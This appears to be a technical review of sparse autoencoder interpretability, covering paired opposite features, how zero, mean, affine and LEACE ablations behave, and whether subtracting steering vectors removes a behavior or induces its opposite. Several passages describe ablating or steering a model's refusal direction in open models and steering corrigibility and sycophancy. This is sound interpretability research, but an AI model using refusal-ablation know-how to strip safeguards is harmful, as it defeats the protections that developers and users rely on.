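The negative scores for near-opposite latents are harder to interpret. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair does not form one axis, while a single signed latent does. But if two decoder directions were exactly opposite, raising one latent would be the same edit as lowering the other, and the pair should behave like a signed latent on the same line. The researchers paired each latent with one that pointed away from it, so perhaps many of the pairs were not opposite enough. Or these lines may have little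 consistent effect on the output in either direction. In both cases, it would be unsafe to assume that a latent's near-opposite partner undoes its effect.

The way the signed latents fire also suggests two separate features more than one continuous quantity. Each latent is zero when the value that decides whether it fires falls between two thresholds. The median gap between these thresholds was 6.7 to 11.7 standard deviations of that value, depending on the site, so the latent is zero on most text. We would expect this if two rare features pointed in opposite directions along one line, but a signed quantity that is usually near zero could look the same.

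### Pairs whose meaning depends on the text

Some pairs show a clear contrast within one text but a different contrast in the next. Sun and colleagues found dense pairs in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B in which one latent stays active over a long stretch of text, and the other often takes over when the topic changes. In one document, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

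They used steering to test whether these contrasts affect what the model writes:

1. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent in the pair had fired.
2. The model wrote one continuation without steering and one steered toward each latent. For the steered versions, they first removed the activation's component along the pair's axis, then added a vector with twice the latent's earlier activation in that document.
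3. A language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or called the result unclear.

They then calculated how often the judgment changed toward the intended latent, among the cases in which steering changed it. This was 76.5% for one pair in layer 12 and 81.5% for one in layer 13. If steering had changed the topic at random between the two, the figure would have been about 50%.

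When the judge instead compared the continuations with phrases from other documents, the share of unclear judgments for the 11 best-performing pairs rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Sun and colleagues suggest that these axes may work like registers, storage slots whose contents can change. The increase is weak evidence for this, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble phrases from an unrelated document, whatever the axis represents. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each axis has one fixed, abstract meaning that is hard to describe. The steering results within each document are more convincing, but they come from the pairs on which steering worked best.

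If such axes are common, the audit by Wieciech and colleagues would have missed them. It used short excerpts, mostly chosen by activation strength, so a contrast that holds only within one document would look like a collection of unrelated topics. The low rate of opposition in the audit therefore applies to contrasts that stay the same across texts.

### Latents that rarely fire together

Two features can also seem opposed because one tends to be active when the other is not. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) calls two latents rivals if their activations are negatively correlated across prompts. Harshavardhan gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B short factual questions from PopQA, sampled 20 answers to each, and compared 200 questions whose answers varied widely with 200 whose answers were more consistent. Negative correlations were significantly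 stronger for the questions with more varied answers at two of the 13 layers tested, layers 0 and 12.

To test whether rivals compete, Harshavardhan took the 20 strongest pairs at layer 10 and steered along the difference between their decoder directions, (d_A − d_B)/‖d_A − d_B‖. At the lowest of three strengths, this changed the model's answer more often than steering along a random direction for 15 of the 20 pairs. It changed 20% of answers on average, compared with 14% for random steering. At twice that strength, the difference direction changed more answers than a random one for 14 pairs, and at four times the strength its advantage weakened further. If both kinds of direction were equally effective, a result of 15 or more pairs out of 20 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time.

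The experiment doesn't isolate competition between rival features, although Harshavardhan describes it as causal evidence that they compete. It counts any change in the answer, without checking whether the answer moved from something related to B toward something related to A. Decoder directions also come from training on real activations, so they may affect the output more than random directions do even when the latents are not rivals. Steering along the difference between two latents with uncorrelated activations would have been a better control. The choice of layer 10 is also odd, because the difference between uncertain and consistent questions was not significant there.

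Two latents can be negatively correlated without competing. Suppose each is fully on for 10% of prompts and off for the rest, and they are never on together. Their correlation is −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11, even if neither affects the other. They might respond to different subjects, such as films and cities. The correlation also doesn't determine the angle between their decoder directions, so even latents that do compete could have directions at right angles and not form an antipodal pair.

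## What an ablation removes when features are paired

When two features, A and B, share an axis, ablating A may also delete B or make the model behave as if B were present. The outcome depends on the ablation method and on where the axis's neutral point is.

### One axis, two readouts

Suppose a network represents A with strength a and B with strength b as a single activation h = a − b along one axis. Later layers read A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h), as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and an SAE has one latent for each side of the axis. The table shows both readouts before and after each kind of ablation, and what the network would compute if A were absent.

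| a, b | h | Readouts of A, B | After directional ablation | After zeroing A's latent | If A were absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

Directional ablation deletes both features. Zeroing A's latent deletes A and leaves inputs that contain only B unchanged. Neither method gives the right result in the last row, where A masks B. Removing A should leave B at 0.5, but that value can't be recovered from h = 0.2. Such inputs should be uncommon, since pairing helps a network most when the two features rarely occur together.

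If directional ablation changes the output, the model uses at least one of the two features on the axis, but the change could come from either. Suppose a test set has 40 prompts with A, 10 with B and 50 with neither, and removing a prompt's feature always makes the model fail on that prompt. Directional ablation removes both features and causes 50 errors, while zeroing A's latent removes only A and causes 40. A researcher who attributes all 50 errors to A overstates its effect by a quarter.

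Averaging can also hide an effect. If A raises a word's logit and B lowers it by the same amount, removing the axis lowers the logit on A prompts and raises it on B prompts, so the average change over a balanced test set is zero. Reporting the two groups of prompts separately avoids both problems.

Zeroing A's latent supports only the claim that the network uses the latent's contribution on inputs where it fires. The latent is already zero on B's inputs, so ablating it changes nothing there, and the lack of an effect is not evidence that B is independent of A.

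A signed latent represents both opposing features, so setting it to zero removes both, much as directional ablation does. The algebra also assumes that the two directions are exactly opposite. Wieciech and colleagues found that near-opposite latents did not behave like a single axis, so for a real pair it is safer to measure how ablating one latent affects the other feature than to infer it from the geometry.

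### Where the neutral point lies

The neutral point was zero in this example, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose h is 2 for inputs with neither feature, 5 for inputs with A and −1 for inputs with B. Later layers then read A as ReLU(h − 2) and B as ReLU(2 − h), and each readout is 3 when its feature is present.

Directional ablation sets h to 0 on every input, and 0 is two thirds of the way from neutral to B. The readout of A falls to 0, as intended, but the readout of B becomes 2 on every input, even those that contained neither feature. On inputs with B, it falls only from 3 to 2.

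A researcher who saw B's behavior appear after this ablation might conclude that A had been suppressing B. Testing the ablation on inputs with neither feature would help rule this out. If B's behavior appears there too, removing A cannot be the cause, because A was absent from those inputs.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is a poor default in general. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviors in a network is not "none". They propose choosing the reference point from data:

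x' = x − proj(x) + proj(r⁻) + αr

Here r⁻ is the average activation on examples without the behavior, r⁺ is the average on examples with it, r = r⁺ − r⁻, and proj gives a vector's component along r. Setting α = 0 moves every activation to the typical position for examples without the behavior, and setting α = 1 moves it to the typical position for examples with it. The α = 0 case, called affine ablation, is directional ablation with proj(r⁻) added back.

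### Comparing replacement values

Suppose 70% of inputs in ordinary text contain neither feature, 20% contain A and 10% contain B. The next table compares several ablations of the axis whose neutral point is at 2. The last column gives the average squared error each ablation causes in the two readouts on this text.

| Ablation | New position | Readouts of A, B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional (zero) | 0 | 0, 2 | 5.50 |
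| Mean over ordinary text | 2.3 | 0.3, 0 | 2.43 |
| Mean over a set with half A, half neutral inputs | 3.5 | 1.5, 0 | 3.15 |
| Affine, with neutral inputs as "absent" examples | 2 | 0, 0 | 2.70 |
| Affine, with B inputs as "absent" examples | −1 | 0, 3 | 9.90 |
| Optimal constant | 2.6 | 0.6, 0 | 2.34 |

Mean ablation comes close to the neutral point on ordinary text, but it leaves half of A in place if half the reference set contains A. Affine ablation depends just as much on its examples. It reaches the neutral point exactly when the "absent" group consists of neutral inputs, but if that group consists of B inputs, trying to remove A turns every input into a full-strength B input.

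The optimal constant does the least damage, but it isn't neutral either. It leans toward A because A is the more common feature.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* divides the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Ablating with any constant deletes both features, and even the best constant causes an error of 2.34. Zero ablation adds another 3.16 through spoofing, because it makes every input resemble B.

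Spoofing can cause most of the damage that an ablation experiment measures. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation of the median attention head or MLP block did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. These figures are for whole components, so the share of damage caused by spoofing could be quite different for a single axis.

Marshall and colleagues tested their method on refusal in ten open models, using Llama 3 70B to judge the answers. In one recurrent network, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, directional ablation produced strings of unrelated characters. Affine ablation, which uses a different reference point, produced fluent text in the same model.

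Zero is sometimes a reasonable value to ablate to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), directional ablation moved activations on harmful prompts toward those on harmless prompts and kept the harmless ones near their usual range. In those models, activations on harmless prompts must already have been fairly near zero on the refusal axis.

Affine ablation doesn't guarantee a neutral result. In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent control by setting α to −0.5 and 1.5 rather than 0 and 1. Moving activations to the average for harmless prompts was not quite enough to stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

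### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure aims for a stronger guarantee, that no linear classifier can detect a concept in the edited activations. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average activation. It then derives the affine edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change:

x' = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that separate the classes, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a single yes-or-no concept, the formula replaces the activation's position along the line between the two class averages with the position that a linear regression would predict from the rest of the activation. If the rest is uncorrelated with that position, the prediction is the overall mean, which is 2.3 for ordinary text in the example.

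*MidSteer* (2026) proves that directional ablation is equivalent to LEACE when activations have a mean of zero, have the same variance in every direction and are uncorrelated. Otherwise the two can differ. LEACE keeps the overall mean and isn't designed to move activations to their typical value when the behavior is absent. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse.

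No affine edit can erase A from a shared axis and keep B. On one axis, such an edit has the form h' = ph + c. If inputs with and without A have different averages, only p = 0 makes the averages equal, but that moves every input to c, which also erases B. Zeroing A's latent can preserve B because this edit isn't affine. It caps h at the neutral point and leaves lower values unchanged.

Linear erasure can also miss a concept completely. If A and B are equally common, inputs with the concept "A or B is present" have an average position of (5 − 1)/2 = 2, the same as inputs without it. LEACE would therefore leave the activations unchanged, although the two ReLU readouts together identify the concept perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that nonlinear predictors may still recover a concept after linear erasure. With paired features, the network's own readouts are such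 predictors.

### An axis that controls confidence

When Sun and colleagues ablated the entropy-related axis in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they set the residual stream's position along the axis to the value given by the SAE's decoder bias rather than to zero. The decoder bias is what the SAE outputs when no latent fires.

Sun and colleagues found the axis by measuring how much of each latent's encoder direction lay in the ten directions with the least influence on the logits. Only 0.4% of latents scored above 0.2, but these included 40% of the layer's dense latents. They then ablated one axis per pair among the highest-scoring latents and, for comparison, 50 randomly chosen latents. The axis shared by latents 14325 and 13748 had by far the largest effect on entropy.

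A direction with little direct influence on the logits can still change the model's confidence, because the normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects the logits. Dividing by the length, 5, turns the first coordinate into 0.6. If an ablation sets the second coordinate to 0, the length becomes 3 and the first coordinate becomes 1. Every logit grows by two thirds, so the model becomes more confident and its entropy falls, as it did in the experiment.

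In this example, zero is the most confident position on the axis because it makes the vector as short as possible, so zero ablation would push the model to an extreme. Positions of 4 and −4 would have the same effect as each other, so the axis could work as a single confidence scale only if the model kept its position mostly on one side of zero. The real axis probably works only partly through normalization, since freezing the normalization reduced the effect of the ablation without eliminating it.

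The experiment cannot assign separate roles to latents 14325 and 13748, because the ablation removes the information that both of them carry.

### Latents that never fire

Ablating a single latent avoids some of these problems, but a researcher may pick a latent that does not respond to the feature. Bal showed this in the toy model with 32 features in 8 dimensions, where the true features are known. Bal trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents, at most 4 of them active at once, then matched each of the 22 features the model represented to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity with it. All 22 similarities were at least 0.90, Bal's threshold for counting a feature as recovered.

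To test a match, Bal activated only that feature, set the matched latent to zero, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. The median of this ratio, called specificity, was about 134. For two features it was exactly zero, because the matched latent did not fire once in 500 tests. Each of these features shared an axis with an opposite feature, and both members of the pair had the same matched latent:

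| Feature | Matched latent | Sign of the match | Tests in which the latent fired | Ablation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | + | 100% | 535 |
| 8 | 78 | − (cosine −0.9997) | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 22 | + | 100% | 347 |
| 5 | 22 | − (cosine −0.9998) | 0% | 0 |

Steering gave the opposite result. Bal switched feature 8 off and forced latent 78 to a negative value, which the SAE never produces. This raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. The same test on feature 5 gave 203, and the median for all matches was about 38. A second, less accurate SAE had three more such cases, with steering specificities of 143 to 261. The five cases involve only three distinct pairs of features, because two pairs appear in both SAEs.

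Bal distinguishes between reading a feature and writing it. A latent reads a feature if its encoder makes it fire when the feature is present. It writes a feature if its decoder direction, added with the right sign, produces that feature. Latent 78 reads feature 1 but can write both features 1 and 8. Monitoring a model requires a latent that reads the feature, while steering requires one that writes it, so showing that a latent works for one use doesn't show that it works for the other.

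If latent 78 points opposite to feature 8, subtracting the latent's direction is the same as adding feature 8, so the steering result follows almost directly from the geometry. The experiment confirms that the direction matters to the toy model, but any method that found the same direction would have worked equally well.

Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned only one latent for each shared axis seems unlikely. Each feature is active on 5% of inputs with a strength between 0 and 1, so failing to rebuild one of them would add about 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017 to the SAE's squared error, if its direction has a length near 1. SAEs with these settings had an average total error of 0.011, so other latents must have been rebuilding features 5 and 8. One of those latents may have pointed in the right direction with a slightly lower similarity, such as 0.999. Bal ignored the sign when matching latents, and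 so would have chosen one at −0.9997 instead. The audit is good evidence against matching latents by unsigned similarity, but weaker evidence that ablation cannot detect the second feature in a pair.

The abstract reports that up to 77% of recovered features had a matched latent that never fired. That percentage comes from 17 of 22 matches in an earlier run of the less accurate SAE, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having a similarity above 0.90. In the later run, 3 of 18 recovered features had a matched latent that never fired.

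Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Since nobody knows the model's true features, Bal estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts met it, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. That is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The audit does not show that the latent that never fired belonged to an antipodal pair.

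Bal recorded activations only at the final token, so the latent may have fired earlier in the prompt. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), zeroing a latent had a non-negligible effect in 548 cases. In 213 of them, the latent never fired at the final token, so its effect came from earlier positions. Before any ablation, it is therefore useful to count how often the latent fires across the whole prompt.

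Unlike zero ablation, mean ablation changes the activations on inputs where a latent is inactive, so ablating one latent of a pair can weaken the opposing feature. In the earlier example, A's latent has an activation of 3 on 20% of inputs, for a mean of 0.6. Setting it to 0.6 on an input with B moves the position from −1 to −0.4, which weakens B.

### Latents that cancel each other

An ablation can also do far more damage than the latent's role suggests. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) traced some of this damage to massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream. These values stretch the activations along one line, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the models they studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

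An SAE could represent a signal along PC1 with a latent that points the same way. It could also combine latents that point mostly in other directions and cancel outside PC1. Suppose PC1 is the first coordinate and the activation is (14, 0). Two latents with directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), each with an activation of 25, write (7, 24) and (7, −24), which add up to (14, 0). The results of removing them are:

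| Latents removed | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (14, 0) | 0 |
| The second | (7, 24) | 625 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 196 |

Removing one latent does about three times as much damage as removing both. Most of the damage from removing one comes from the uncancelled 24, which is unrelated to the signal the pair represented.

The decoder directions of these latents have a cosine similarity of −0.84, so a search for opposing directions might flag them as a pair. But they fire together, which latents for the two ends of an axis never do. The antipodality score that Sun and colleagues use would distinguish the two cases, because latents that fire on the same inputs have similar encoder directions.

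TopK SAEs allow this arrangement because they limit only how many latents fire. The two latents above have a total activation of 50, while a single aligned latent would need only 14. A penalty on the size of activations therefore favors aligned latents. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. They measured a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss increased when they set the latent to zero, and counted it as recurring if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

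Without the penalty, about 47 of the 50 latents that looked most important under ablation did not recur across training runs, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Two of Delisle and Tan's measurements bear on whether broken cancellation is the cause. First, they removed only the part of each important latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This still caused 98% of the damage in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But it also caused all of the damage in the Gemma 2 models, where most of the important latents do recur, so this test alone cannot distinguish a canceling latent from an ordinary one. Second, they measured cancellation more directly. They added up the squared lengths of the contributions that a group of PC1-related latents made outside PC1, and divided by the squared length of their sum. A high ratio means the contributions cancel. The ratio was 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B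 and 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 1 for random groups of latents.

A better reference value doesn't solve this problem. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred. Excluding latents partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking raised the share that recurred to 77.5% in GPT-2, and to between 81.5% and 96% in the eight other models in the main comparison. It also lowered the average effect of ablating a top-50 latent in GPT-2 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats, so most of the original effect had come from latents tied to PC1. Ablating a unit can hide its importance when later components compensate for the loss, but it exaggerates that importance when it breaks a cancellation.

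The corrected rankings were also somewhat more useful for changing behavior. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and altered them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. An edit succeeded only if it also left the preference unchanged when only another noun changed. Correcting the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B, and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was about 64% with or without the correction.

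### Ablations that give the same answer twice

If an ablation result reflects the network rather than one training run of the SAE, another SAE should reproduce it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives a small example from a network that reconstructs the direction of neutrinos. In each of four SAEs trained from different seeds, removing a latent related to brightness changed the angular error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees. Removing the latents that the paper calls clean and auxiliary readouts changed it by at most 0.05 degrees.

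The paper also varied the brightness latent's activation. Moving it either above or below its natural value made the predictions worse, giving a V-shaped curve. The latent supports the prediction, but a higher activation does not simply mean "more" of something. Zero ablation alone would have shown only that removing the latent does damage. Varying the activation in both directions could also help with paired features, by showing whether zero is a neutral position on their axis or another harmful one.

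Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran a larger test on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each pair of SAEs, Li matched the latents one to one by the similarity of their decoder directions, taking the sign into account. Li then ablated a latent, separately ablated its match in the other SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, δ and δ':

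error = Σ‖δ' − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if the second change is in the same direction as the first but half as large, the error is exactly 0.25 and the pair passes.

| Encoder and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) |

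When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Chance agreement therefore can't explain the results, and many ablations measure something that independent SAEs share.

Only pairs whose encoder and decoder similarities were both above 0.7 passed in these three settings. This fits Bal's point that a latent's decoder direction does not determine when it fires. But 208 of the 512 pairs that met both conditions in DINOv2's layer 6 still failed. A rule that compared what the two latents added to the activations made 23 to 34 errors per 2,560 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two similarities.

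These results support using latent ablation in vision encoders when the effect replicates with a second SAE. They provide less evidence about antipodal pairs, because Li did not report results separately for latents with a near-opposite partner. Two SAEs could also produce the same ablation effect and still share a bias, such as a zero that lies away from the neutral point.

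## Whether subtracting a direction removes a behavior or induces its opposite

Subtracting a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so the result for each input depends on where its activation started. If features A and B point in opposite directions along the same axis, a subtraction just large enough to remove A from one input can produce B in another where A was weaker.

### A fixed dose on a shared axis

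Suppose again that an input's position is h = a − b, with the neutral point at 0, and that later layers read A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). The table shows the effect of subtracting a dose of 1 from every input's position. In the last column, B has no effect until −h exceeds 0.3, so later layers read it as ReLU(−h − 0.3).

| Input | h before | h after | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of B with a threshold |
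|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A at 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B at 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The dose removes A from every input, but it also turns a neutral input into a full-strength B input. The push toward B is weaker when A is present, because part of the dose goes into canceling A.

A researcher who tests the dose only on inputs with A at 0.8 can easily miss the problem, because the B readout there is only 0.2, or zero if B has a threshold. Without a threshold, the B readout is 1.0 on inputs that contain neither feature. If these make up 90% of ordinary inputs and the other 10% contain A at 0.8, the average B readout in use is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.92.

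Thresholds can make a fixed dose safe if they are large enough. Suppose later layers read A only above t_A and B only below −t_B, and the strongest A input lies at h_max. Removing A everywhere takes a dose of at least h_max − t_A, while keeping B out of neutral inputs limits the dose to t_B. Both conditions can hold only if

h_max ≤ t_A + t_B

No single dose works when h_max = 1, t_A = 0 and t_B = 0.3, but a dose of 0.5 works if both thresholds are 0.5. Directional ablation avoids this trade-off when the neutral point is at zero, because it subtracts 0.8 from the first input and nothing from the neutral one, but it also deletes B.

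### Two-sided features and on-or-off features

As a rule of thumb, some features are two-sided and others are either on or off. Sentiment runs from very negative through neutral to very positive, so subtracting a positive-sentiment vector should turn praise into criticism. Refusal may be closer to an on-or-off feature. If so, a large subtraction has no opposite behavior to induce, and ablation is the better way to turn refusal off.

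The rule is less reliable for paired features. An on-or-off feature can share its axis with an unrelated one, in which case subtracting past the neutral point would induce the other feature. The same feature can also look two-sided with one steering vector and on-or-off with another, depending on the contrasting examples used to build each vector.

A theoretical model by Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, makes this second point easy to see. In their model, the logits are a linear function of the activation, and training has fitted the data perfectly. It follows that steering with strength α changes the probability p(z) of each next token z to

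p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(α M(z))

where M(z) measures, on a log scale, how much likelier the token is after the positive examples than after the negative ones.

Suppose the next token is "happy" with probability 0.1, "sad" with probability 0.1 and "table" with probability 0.8. If the negative examples are sad texts, M might be 1 for "happy", −1 for "sad" and 0 for "table". If they are random texts, M might be 1 for "happy" and 0 for both "sad" and "table".

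| Negative examples | α | happy | sad | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no steering) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sad texts | 2 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Sad texts | −2 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Random texts | −2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

Subtracting a vector computed by contrasting happy texts with sad ones replaces happiness with sadness, while subtracting one computed by contrasting happy texts with random ones mostly just removes happiness. In practice the difference would be less sharp. Happy texts probably make "sad" less likely than random texts do, so subtracting the second vector would also make "sad" somewhat more likely. Still, a reversal under subtraction may reflect the choice of examples more than how the network stores the feature.

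### Sentiment in both directions

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) steered sentiment in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a difference-of-means vector, computed from positive and negative sentences, and with its reverse. They scored each method by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a classifier judged that the steered answer expressed the prompt's own sentiment more strongly than the unsteered answer did.

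| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentiment vector | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Subtracting the sentiment vector | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Subtracting the vector made answers to negative prompts more negative 72% of the time and rarely made answers to positive prompts more positive. Adding it had the opposite effect, as we would expect if sentiment is two-sided.

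Steering with either sign was better at weakening the opposing sentiment than at strengthening the intended one. The standard test set had only 25 prompts for each sentiment, so if steering had no effect, a win rate of 0.64 or more would still occur about 11% of the time, and a rate of 0.16 or less under 0.1% of the time.

The conceptor in the last row is an alternative to steering toward one pole. It is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a concept's activations are large and shrinks the others:

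C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here R is the average of xxᵀ over activations x from both poles, and α controls how many directions the matrix keeps. The matrix multiplies an activation's component along each direction by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the strength of R in that direction. With α = 1 and strengths of 9 and 0.25, the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.2, so (2, 1) becomes (1.8, 0.2) and (−2, −1) becomes (−1.8, −0.2). Each activation stays on its original side of the axis, so scaling the result up strengthens whichever pole the activation already pointed toward.

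Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the conceptor amplifies both poles. The evidence for the negative pole is weak, since 0.48 is about what we would expect if the conceptor had no effect. Their multiple-choice test on politics is a little more informative. The unsteered model gave left-leaning answers 70% of the time and right-leaning ones 22%, and the conceptor raised the left-leaning share to 84%. With a system prompt describing the model as a Republican, the conceptor slightly raised both shares, from 50% to 54% and from 44% to 46%, and neutral answers became less common.

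The complement of a conceptor, I − C, suppresses a concept by shrinking both positive and negative activations along the concept's directions. For example, if it scales the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, it turns (2, 1) into (0.2, 0.8) and (−2, −1) into (−0.2, −0.8). Like directional ablation, it should weaken a behavior without inducing its opposite, but it would also weaken any feature represented in the opposite direction.

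Researchers who measure only the behavior they are trying to suppress can find it hard to tell whether subtraction removed it or induced its opposite. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared subtracting a sycophancy vector with adding vectors for critical personas as ways to make a model less sycophantic. In a Qwen model, the two methods had similar effects at moderate steering strengths. Sycophancy would fall whether the model had stopped flattering the user or had started to disagree for the sake of it. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to measure unwarranted disagreement separately.

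### What a steering vector already subtracts

Even adding a steering vector involves some subtraction, because the vector is the difference between two average activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) that ordinary SAEs cannot represent the subtracted part. They built a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents that fired on the positive or negative prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. Adding the vector should therefore reduce these latents' activations, but the SAE gave them an activation of zero because it does not allow negative values.

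This share is expected if the two sets of prompts have about the same number of distinctive features, because about half the latents should then be more active on the negative set. But it also means that subtracting the vector *adds* many features typical of the negative examples.

An SAE can also misrepresent a negative component as a positive one. Latent 14004 fired strongly on negative prompts but not on positive ones, so the corrigibility vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either, but its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with latent 14004's. If a vector has a component of −5 along latent 14004 and nothing else, its component along latent 3517 is −5 × −0.82 = 4.1. The vector therefore activated latent 3517 in the SAE, although the more natural reading is that it suppressed latent 14004.

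Feeding a steering vector to an SAE has another problem, which signed latents would not fix. The SAE's encoder adds offsets suited to ordinary activations, which are much longer vectors than steering vectors. The most active latent for the corrigibility vector had an activation of 95, but it still had an activation of 89 when Mayne and colleagues gave the SAE a vector of zeros. They suggest decomposing the activations on positive and negative prompts separately, then subtracting one set of latent activations from the other. This keeps the SAE's inputs realistic and allows negative differences.

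### Vectors that steer backwards

In the cases so far, adding a vector has promoted a behavior. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports vectors that suppress a concept when added and promote it when subtracted. These vectors still detect the concept well, because activations on texts that show the concept lie further along them.

One study computed difference-of-means vectors for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring immediate rewards), refusal and truthfulness from the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. If a head detected a concept well, the study steered it with a range of positive and negative doses, discarding those that degraded the model's answers. One head in Qwen ranked a wealth-seeking answer above another answer 97% of the time, yet wealth-seeking fell steadily as the dose rose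 from negative to positive.

Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of model and concept, but they picked the strongest three in each, so this result doesn't show how common such vectors are. They give fuller counts for Gemma 3 12B, summed over the five concepts. A vector's effect here is the gap between the best average score on one side of zero and the worst on the other.

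| Steered output | Vectors tested | Inverted, effect of at least 0.3 | Regular, effect of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention heads | 529 | 42 | 52 |
| Whole layers (residual stream) | 91 | 0 | 9 |

Among single heads, strong inverted vectors were nearly as common as strong regular ones, although most heads had neither kind of effect. In the residual stream, where researchers do most of their steering, there was no strong inversion, and the largest inverted effect was 0.25, for refusal.

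Torop and colleagues measured how steering one head changed later heads that also detect the concept. Regular vectors moved the later heads toward their usual state when the concept is present, and inverted vectors toward their usual state when it is absent. The average shift distinguished inverted from regular vectors with 82% accuracy, before the model had generated any text. They describe this pattern as a correlate of inversion, not an explanation of it.

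Opposing units may explain the inverted heads, though nobody has tested this. The output of a suppressor such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small would be a good detector of the word it suppresses, but adding more of that output would suppress the word further. If some of the inverted heads are suppressors, their role in the network would explain the inversion without an opposing feature on the same axis.

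Inference-Time Intervention, an established steering method, selects the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues flipped the sign for heads that their measure classified as inverted, which improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

Flipping the sign does not fix every vector that steers the wrong way. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered the residual stream of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three of four tasks, difference-of-means vectors had the wrong sign in at least one model, although the wrong-way shifts listed in the paper are small, between 0.006 and 0.028 in probability. The paper attributes the problem to a few directions along which the model's response curves sharply.

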